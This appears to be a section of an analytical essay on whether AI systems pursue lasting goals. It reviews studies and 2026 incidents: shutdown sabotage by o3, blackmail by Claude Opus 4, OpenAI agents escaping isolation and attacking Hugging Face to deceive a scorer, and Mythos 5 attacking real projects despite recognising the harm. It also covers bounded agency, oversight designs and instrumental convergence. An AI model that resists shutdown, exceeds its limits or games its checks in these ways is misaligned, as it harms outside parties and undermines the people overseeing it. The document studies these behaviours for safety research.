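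### Consistent answers about preferences

If training gave models values of their own, their choices might reveal a stable ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models many choices between two outcomes and tested whether a single scale of values could explain the answers. The method assigns each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². It predicts that the model chooses A over B with probability

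P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1, B's is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the prediction is Φ(1), or about 84%. Circular preferences, like those of Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, fit no such scale. More capable models gave answers that fitted better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models become more capable.

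The experiment measures what models say they would choose. A model might rank outcomes consistently because its training text does, yet never act to bring about the outcome it ranks first. Forcing a choice also produces an answer where the model may have no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to survey questions about values were unstable when the presentation changed. A stated preference would show a goal in the sense relevant here only if it influenced what the model does on tasks that never mention it.

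### Threats of shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested in 2025 whether models would let a computer switch them off. While working through simple mathematics problems, the models received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Without instructions, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

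Most of this resistance looks like pursuit of the assigned task. The model had been told to solve the problems, and the initial instructions didn't say that shutdown took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, told models explicitly that it did, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that some models, including Grok 4, still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to. Even those models may have been trying to finish the problems, as the user had asked earlier.

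Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did the same in most of theirs. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but didn't end it.

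Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* raises the usual objection that such scenarios are highly artificial and constrained. The test scenario leaves the model few effective options besides blackmail and places the damaging email where the model is sure to read it. A program that learned from novels might just be continuing the plot. Anthropic's own data includes evidence against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in about 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. However, Anthropic found a year later that a model's statements are poor evidence of what it has concluded.

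### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to share a message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' work. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

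Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents found a way to produce the right flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

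AI analysts tagged the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
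| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents joined the attack mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or other agents' records. Only a quarter joined because of an assignment or division of labour, and most of the others came to the attack on their own, as a way to pass the test. Levine, by contrast, describes the attack as a goal that another AI agent supplied.

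The agents knew that nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another conceded that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The instructions had said plainly that only the specified flaw would count, so the agents were going against the wording of the request to try to pass the test. This is what Christiano's argument about reward predicts. But every agent was working on the same benchmark under the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have the same aim in another kind of work.

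It is harder to explain from the assignment why agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, just to give the others information. One gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to. A system that cared above all about its own continued operation would be very unlikely to volunteer for this. But the volunteers often had little to lose, because they had nearly run out of budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them. At least one agent abandoned an experiment when it seemed to endanger its own result. An OpenAI researcher also noted that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some cases. The agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

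A few agents did observe limits. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after the request was vetoed on ethical grounds. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so.

All of this depends on the agents' written reasoning and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They had no time to check the motive tags closely. They also couldn't repeat the episode with a different instruction to see whether the agents' aim changed, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model behind most of the attack, even from its own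 researchers.

### Replaying an attack with different information

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could do that after an incident of its own. It had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and some safety filters were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, of which 10 involved unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

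In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack. They edited the scaffold's summary of the model's earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, as though the model had already learned it. They then let it continue for up to 50 turns, using simulated tools with no internet connection. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

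After about four edits that added information about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with as many as 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the attacks fell to 3 in 25.

The three remaining attacks are the closest these replays come to showing an aim that persists after an instruction changes, but they are ambiguous. The instruction was in the model's own notes, where it contradicted other passages. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally come in the instructions from the developer or user. With only 25 samples, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

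Hägele and colleagues divide errors into squared bias and variance, and their method can be applied to these numbers. If an attack counts as 1 and restraint as 0, a model that attacks with probability p has a total error of p. Of this, p² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the variance share is 1 − p. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its original runs, so variance was 79% of the error, which fits the view that AI failures resemble industrial accidents. In the replays without the order, it attacked every time, so the variance share was zero. The comparison is rough, because the nine original runs differ in severity and the replays all start from the worst of them. But it suggests that a model can come to a harmful plan erratically and then pursue it very consistently.

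Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasons towards the conclusion that lets it carry on.

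Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended somewhat on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three Claude models. Depending on the model, the reasoning considered harm at all in 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks.

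The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because of awareness of being in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

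### Anthropic's own incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. They were not told which systems they could attack. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, it stated that it was in a simulation.

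Anthropic also replayed parts of this run. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the task history, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but misread it when the correct answer would have meant giving up the attack.

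Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which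 was true in this test.

Claude also overstepped in smaller ways in other tests and in Anthropic's own use of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Anthropic says that the known cases did minimal damage. In each, Claude went past a limit as a hurried employee might, and its behavior can be explained without any goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

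### Over-eager work or lasting aims

The case for explaining this behaviour as over-eager work rests on how much a clear order changes it. In Palisade's first tests, an instruction to allow shutdown cut sabotage by o3 from 79 runs in 100 to 7. An order not to attack cut Mythos 5's attacks from every sample to 3 in 25. Opus 4.7 held back when it saw signs that it lacked authorisation. The harmful plans also served the assigned task, or at least a passing score in it. The exceptions in the Hugging Face attack mostly involved agents helping others to pass. On this reading, developers have been much better at training systems to finish difficult jobs than at training them to respect limits along the way.

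People who suspect that models have lasting goals can point out that a model with the goal of completing its assignment and one with the goal of passing its checks would both have attacked in nearly all of these tests, so Anthropic might have found no goal beyond the task even if one existed. The Hugging Face agents had explicit rules about what counted as success and worked for days to get round them. The bad reasoning in Mythos 5 also always favoured continuing, which is odd if the model was merely confused about its orders.

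On balance, the evidence fits over-eager work better than a lasting aim to pass checks, though such an aim is a serious possibility. There is little support for larger lasting goals, such as surviving or gaining power. The Hugging Face agents collected credentials and access, but mostly to beat a scorer, and some gave up their own runs in the process.

As in the accounting project, cancelling the task partway through would help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent has started to tamper with a scorer when the user writes that the test is over, that the user wants a score of zero, and that the agent should now do something unrelated. An over-eager agent should stop, because tampering no longer serves any assignment. An agent whose goal is to pass checks has a reason to continue, or to return to the scorer when the new task gives it a chance. Repeated tampering across unrelated tasks,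 after clear orders from the user, would be strong evidence of a goal that instructions don't control. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose in training.

Such an experiment would need many runs. If an agent ignores a cancellation 1% of the time, there is about a 78% chance (0.99^25) that 25 runs will all miss the problem, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agent would also have to treat the situation as real, and AISI is still trying to build simulations realistic enough for GPT-6 Astra to do so.

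## Limited agency and the pressure to extend it

A firm can give an AI system bounded agency, which is goal pursuit limited in duration, scope or permitted actions, without first finding out whether the system has lasting goals. In the accounting project, the firm might end every run after eight hours, restrict the system to the tax module, and let it draft an application but not send one. The firm might also rely on the system to follow its current instruction, so that the directors' cancellation replaces the old aim.

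The time limit, the file permissions and the missing "send" function are part of the scaffold. They constrain the model whatever its goals, unless it finds a way around them. Whether the model obeys the current instruction depends on its weights. Both kinds of limit failed in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found a shared message board and disregarded the written rules of their test.

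An agent limited to eight-hour runs can still pursue the same aim for months if the scaffold passes notes from one run to the next. The time limit is more useful when a person checks the files that the next run starts from.

Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, divide agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They want to raise intelligence as far as possible while limiting the other two. Restricting a system's permissions limits its affordances, but limiting its goal-directedness is harder because it requires a different way of training.

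### Reviewing the work an hour at a time

In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt described how developers could train a system for a six-month objective without scoring the final result. A person reviews what the system did during one hour and rates how much those actions seem to help with the objective. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, so one project could supply 1,040 ratings, or 52 if the reviewer looked at a random 5%. Training on the final result would provide only one score, after six months.

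Each rating depends only on what the reviewer can see of that hour. The discount factor γ drops to zero when the hour ends, so any foresight has to come from the reviewer's judgment. Suppose that in the first month the system quietly weakens a test so that faulty invoices will pass it in the fifth month. Training on the final approval would reinforce this sabotage along with everything else that led to approval. An hourly reviewer would mark the sabotage down if they noticed it, and even if they missed it, their rating would give it no credit for what it achieves four months later.

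The system therefore learns to do what a reviewer will think is helpful, rather than to get the software approved. Greenblatt thought this made it far less likely to want the long-term outcome, though it might learn to pursue some other proxy for good ratings. It could still flatter the reviewer or make a wasted hour look productive in its write-up. But training doesn't reward it for spending one hour on a deception that helps it in another.

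Karnofsky's version uses random audits. A person picks a step the system took, has it generate a few alternatives, and rates them all by how good they seem, without knowing how they will turn out. Karnofsky concedes in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies* that the system still has plenty of scope to do harm, but says training never pushes it in that direction. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that he didn't know what a "step" was. Someone who stares into space for an hour and then writes down a plan might have taken one step or thousands. If the whole hour counts as one step, training rewards whatever thinking produced a well-rated plan, including thinking that no reviewer saw.

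The method may also make the system less capable. Suppose the system could spend its first week either writing invoice code or building a tool that tracks changes in the tax rules. The reviewer sees the point of the code but not of the tool, and rates the code 7 out of 10 and the tool 4. If the tool would have saved two months later, hourly review has trained the system to avoid the better plan. Greenblatt thought the size of this loss was unclear, since ratings can differ a lot from the ideal without making the system much less useful. Training on six-month outcomes would also be very expensive, so developers may have no better option.

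### Motives that don't have to be perfect

Yudkowsky and Soares worry that training will give AI a mix of strange drives that lead to good scores in training but would be catastrophic in a more powerful system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, replied to them in a 2025 essay. He grants that if a superintelligence cared about the long-term state of the world, had slightly wrong values and pursued them as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to people. He also thinks current methods will probably produce values that are at least slightly wrong.

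Carlsmith concludes that developers shouldn't try to build a system with long-term motives that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. Developers need systems that follow instructions safely, which requires a dependable refusal to go rogue but not motives of that kind. Carlsmith's definition of going rogue includes resisting shutdown as well as taking over the world.

A motive to refuse certain actions can tolerate more error than a motive to bring about an ideal future. If a system's picture of that future is slightly wrong, the system becomes more dangerous as it gets better at bringing it about, whereas odd reasons for refusing do damage only in cases where they fail. An accountant who won't forge records is safe in that respect whether the refusal comes from principle, fear of prison or a superstition about signatures, provided it holds whenever forgery is possible. Carlsmith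 compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many real uses even though specially altered pictures can fool them in ways that would never fool a person.

In his account, a system's incentive to go rogue depends on how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the available rogue actions, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Bounded agency mainly reduces the desire for power. A system that only wants one application approved by Friday has little use for control over a tax authority's computers, though it may want that control enough to go rogue if there is no other way to get the approval.

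Carlsmith found it somewhat reassuring that the models of 2025 often behaved well in situations unlike their training, but the incidents of summer 2026 weaken that reassurance. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 could identify that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. The incidents do support another of Carlsmith's observations, that misbehaving models mostly pursue goals people can easily recognise, such as finishing the task, and have not yet gone rogue for some alien long-term goal.

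Carlsmith also describes how his approach could fail. A system with a long-term aim and a set of prohibitions may look for the nearest permitted option. If it is forbidden to invent test records, for example, it might hire a contractor who is likely to invent them. It might also fake good behaviour during training. And its refusals have to work the first time they matter, which is harder to ensure when its motives are too strange to predict. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on refusals from systems smarter than people, and wants to use earlier systems to quickly find something better.

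### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio's team, proposes a system with no goals, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The system could help scientists with research, help build more capable AI safely, and check the actions that AI agents propose.

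Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the question-answering part in more detail and argued mathematically that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous. A model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, so their design first uses software to turn most of the training text into records of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026), which fits the design into a wider safety system, gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made the statement, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

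Training then scores the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after it answers a question can change its score, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast what an answer would cause. Those effects may appear as ordinary records in the data for a later version, but developers must not choose between versions based on the effects of their answers. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses among them by rules people can inspect.

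Finally, a guardrail checks each output before release. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the output is released (p₁) and if it is withheld (p₀), and blocks the output when

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers set. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block it. But the same threshold would let through an answer that raised the probability from 20% to 30%, because the left side is then only 0.54. Designers would need a much lower threshold wherever the harm is already likely. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false for a doctor who urgently needs a diagnosis.

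The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Untrained Predictors, which have random weights, can be grouped by the size of their errors. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups, and C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

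The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in the training score favours dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot did them severe harm. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

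They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. This matters because mistakes often share a cause. If a Predictor had a 1% chance of wrongly believing that flattery is harmless, that one belief might produce all 10,000 misjudgments, and the chance of making them all would be close to 1%.

Nobody can yet calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar errors, which could show that an estimate of R is too low but couldn't prove it right. They also specify what the software that rewrites the sources must achieve, without supplying the software. The result of 2026 is therefore a conditional proof about a design that nobody has built at full scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

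The first product will be a guardrail, which The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes as a tool to attach to existing commercial models. The non-agent will therefore first be used to supervise agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Such an agent would be easy to build. The 2025 proposal explains that someone could ask the system what to do to achieve a goal and keep feeding it the results, much like the daily question in the accounting project.

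A critic of the 2025 proposal argued that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and that a superintelligent system could choose the one that suited its own goals without anyone noticing. The 2026 design leaves less room for this because the Predictor must assign probabilities to competing theories according to how well they explain the data. With limited computing power, though, it can only approximate the correct probabilities.

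### The cost of waiting for a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern first published in 2016, argues that people will not be content with systems that only advise. Half of the argument is that human approval adds delay. If a job has 100 steps, and each step takes one minute of machine time and ten minutes of human approval, the job takes 100 × (1 + 10) = 1,100 minutes, or more than 18 hours. Without approval, it takes 100 minutes.

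Approval slows the job by a larger factor when the machine is faster. If each step takes six seconds of machine time, the job takes 1,010 minutes with approval and 10 without, so approval makes it 101 times as long, up from 11 times with the slower machine. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can at most double its speed unless it removes the overseer.

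Human approval can also lose its value as a check. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Similarly, an approver who can no longer judge the work may still spend ten minutes on each step and catch almost nothing.

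But a firm can have a person approve only the steps that could do serious damage. If there are ten of these, the job takes 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 minutes, which saves 90% of the time that dropping all approvals would save. An automatic guardrail that took six seconds per step would add ten minutes. A reliable guardrail would therefore greatly reduce the pressure to remove people from the steps that matter most, although somebody has to know in advance which steps those are.

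Whether an approval is worth ten minutes depends on what it prevents. If one step in 1,000 would cause an accident and the approver always caught it, preventing each accident would take 10,000 minutes of approvals, or about four weeks of one person's work. That is probably a reasonable amount of work to prevent a false tax filing but far too much to prevent a badly named file.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be allowed to act as an agent. If a firm asks it for the best plan using the firm's available resources, those resources include the AI itself. In the accounting project, an unbiased comparison of plans might well rank "let the system do it" first, even if the system has no desire to act.

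### Learning by choosing

Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run will learn more from the same effort than one that has to take whatever data it gets.

Suppose a laboratory knows a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and wants the melting point to within one degree. A fixed plan that tests every degree takes about 1,000 tests. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten tests (2^10 = 1,024). Few real problems can be divided this neatly, but Gwern cites theoretical results that show the same kind of gap between fixed and adaptive plans.

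Gwern's other main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional player. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in the human games. Language models have followed a somewhat similar course, from prediction to reinforcement learning.

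Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so having more options can't make it worse. This holds for an ideal agent that knows when to stop acting, but agents produced by real training may not know when to stop. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, would have done better to submit their answers and stop.

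A system also needs much less agency to learn by making choices than to run a company. The melting-point program chooses its experiments with no aim beyond the measurement, and AlphaGo explored only moves on a Go board. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal holds that a system can design good experiments from its probability estimates alone, without being trained as an agent. Gwern's evidence is therefore stronger support for giving systems choices while they learn and compute than for letting them take actions such as sending emails.

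### Take-up in 2026

Both halves of the argument were fairly accurate about the direction of the market. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

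The Muse figure counts accounts, so it doesn't measure how many people let the agent spend money without asking first. Consumer agents also still need approval for some actions, such as the user's permission before a dot claims a refund. People have clearly accepted agents that act on their behalf within limits, but a company could remove most of those limits by changing settings.

Google DeepMind's experience is a better test of whether people stop taking part in the work when speed matters. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), by October 2026 AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, which is roughly what Gwern's arithmetic implies when people are still involved in so many changes.

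One year's figure isn't enough to tell whether the 88% reflects a choice to keep control or the limits of the models. If the limits are the reason, the share should fall as the models improve, and Gwern will have been right, but early. If the share stays high while the models get much more reliable, the company has probably decided that the checks are worth the delay.

Companies sometimes reduce agency too. Anthropic removed live internet access from its internal evaluations after Claude overstepped limits on real websites. A later reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* explains why such reductions may be temporary. Safety researchers are reassured when a language model doesn't work hard on long-range goals by itself, but investors see this as a fault to fix.

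### Two claims about safe tools

People often defend the claim that nobody can build a safe non-agent with evidence for a different claim, that somebody will build agents anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both claims. It argues that engineers can't make AI docile just by wishing, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It also points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

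Ten million Muse accounts are good evidence that companies will build agents, but they don't show whether a company that wanted a safe tool could make one. The Scientist AI proof addresses that question, but its conclusion depends on its assumptions. One unsolved problem is that a system may have worked out things that its stated answers don't reflect, and Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly deals with this.

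If safe AI systems that aren't agents are possible, a careful developer could build one and ask it how to defend against other people's agents. The remaining problems would be competition and law. If such systems are impossible, a ban on agents wouldn't be enough, because a company trying to build a powerful tool could build an agent by accident.

An intermediate position is that safe non-agents are possible but will arrive too late or be too weak to compete. Gwern's argument about learning supports this position best. How convincing it is depends on how much a firm loses when its agents misbehave, which a comparison of agents' and non-agents' abilities leaves out.

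### Choosing tools by law

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. He thinks governments can stop companies from building the dangerous kind of agent. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues against a race between the United States and China to build AGI, and in favour of "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His definition is broader than Karnofsky's, since a self-driving car could meet it even though it acts without approval.

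Tegmark argues that tools could provide most of what people hope to get from AI, including better medicine, whereas a country that won the race to AGI would have built something it didn't know how to control. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to impose binding safety standards on its own companies, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, without waiting for a treaty. The two countries could then press others to do the same.

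This is a reasonable answer to the argument from market pressure. Drug companies would also save time and money by skipping clinical trials, and the law mostly stops them. But a regulator can examine a medicine before it goes on sale, whereas a customer can turn an approved AI tool into an agent with a short script. Standards for models would also need rules about actions, such as requiring a named person to approve every tax filing or large payment. In the example of the 100-step job, such rules might keep the ten approvals that matter and drop the other ninety.

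A country that stayed with tools would also give up some economic growth, and its government would have to believe the danger justified the loss. Tegmark's case depends heavily on governments sharing his view that nobody can control AGI. A government would have a selfish reason to race if it trusted its own laboratories to control AGI, or feared that a rival's laboratories could.

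## What each expectation implies for AI risk

A government deciding whether to give up growth for safer AI tools needs to know which dangers it would avoid. An AI would need goals of its own to take power for itself. Without them, it could still do great harm by obeying a careless request or a malicious person, by letting whoever commands it rule without other people's help, or by gradually making human decisions irrelevant.

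### Takeover and instrumental convergence

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a system reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The argument doesn't assume that an AI would value power for its own sake. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither can pursue its goal after someone switches it off. If the claim is true, a forecaster doesn't need to know an advanced AI's final goals to predict that it will resist people.

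These reasons last only as long as the goal does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, and adds that survival would then be useful only until the coffee arrives. The same is true of resources. Suppose a system could spend 5 hours getting extra computers that would double its speed. With 6 hours of work left, getting them would be a mistake, because the job would take 5 + 3 = 8 hours. With 1,000 hours left, it would cut the job to 5 + 500 = 505 hours. A system whose goal never ended would nearly always have a reason to look for more computers.

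An oracle that carries out long tasks has some reasons to gather resources, but those reasons end when the request does. Even a short task can give an AI reason to seize resources if nothing else would work, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials to pass a test.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecast of takeover depends on the claim about permanent disempowerment, which is true only of agents that care very little about anything that would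 hold them back.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses mathematics to test the claim about pursuing power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI whose desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and works out which choices it would probably make. Given any two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that the AI tends to choose actions with more certain results, to keep its present desires, and to leave itself more choices for later.

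For example, suppose the AI can see ten prizes, one offered each day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will pass that prize up 90% of the time. Gallow shows that this apparent taste for power can work against survival. Suppose instead that the AI can either stop safely or play Russian roulette. If it plays, it has a one-in-six chance of being destroyed, and if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an AI with random desires will probably play.

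A tendency can also be real but too weak to matter. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. Gallow thinks that keeping one's present goals is the most plausible of the supposedly universal means, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require even that.

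Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. Power does help with most goals, but an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't tell which option gives it more power. Control of a newspaper is more useful than control of a steelworks for some goals and less useful for others. Near-absolute power helps with almost any goal, so instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of an agent with a good chance of getting it. On this account, it helps little in predicting what an office assistant will do, and much more in predicting what a system that could defeat every government will do.

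Gallow's random draw is also unlike training. Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, or that it may want nothing at all. Instrumental convergence only describes what lasting goals would lead to, so we can't use it to determine whether a system has them.

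Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the starting point, arguing in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that attributing goals to machines is a fallacy. One reply is that a language model in a scaffold, Tarsney's example, already acts on an objective that its user types in, whatever we call it. Mueller could rightly answer that this objective belongs to the user. But we need experiments, not a rule about the word "goal", to find out whether training also leaves a system with aims that no user gave it.

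### Obeying too well

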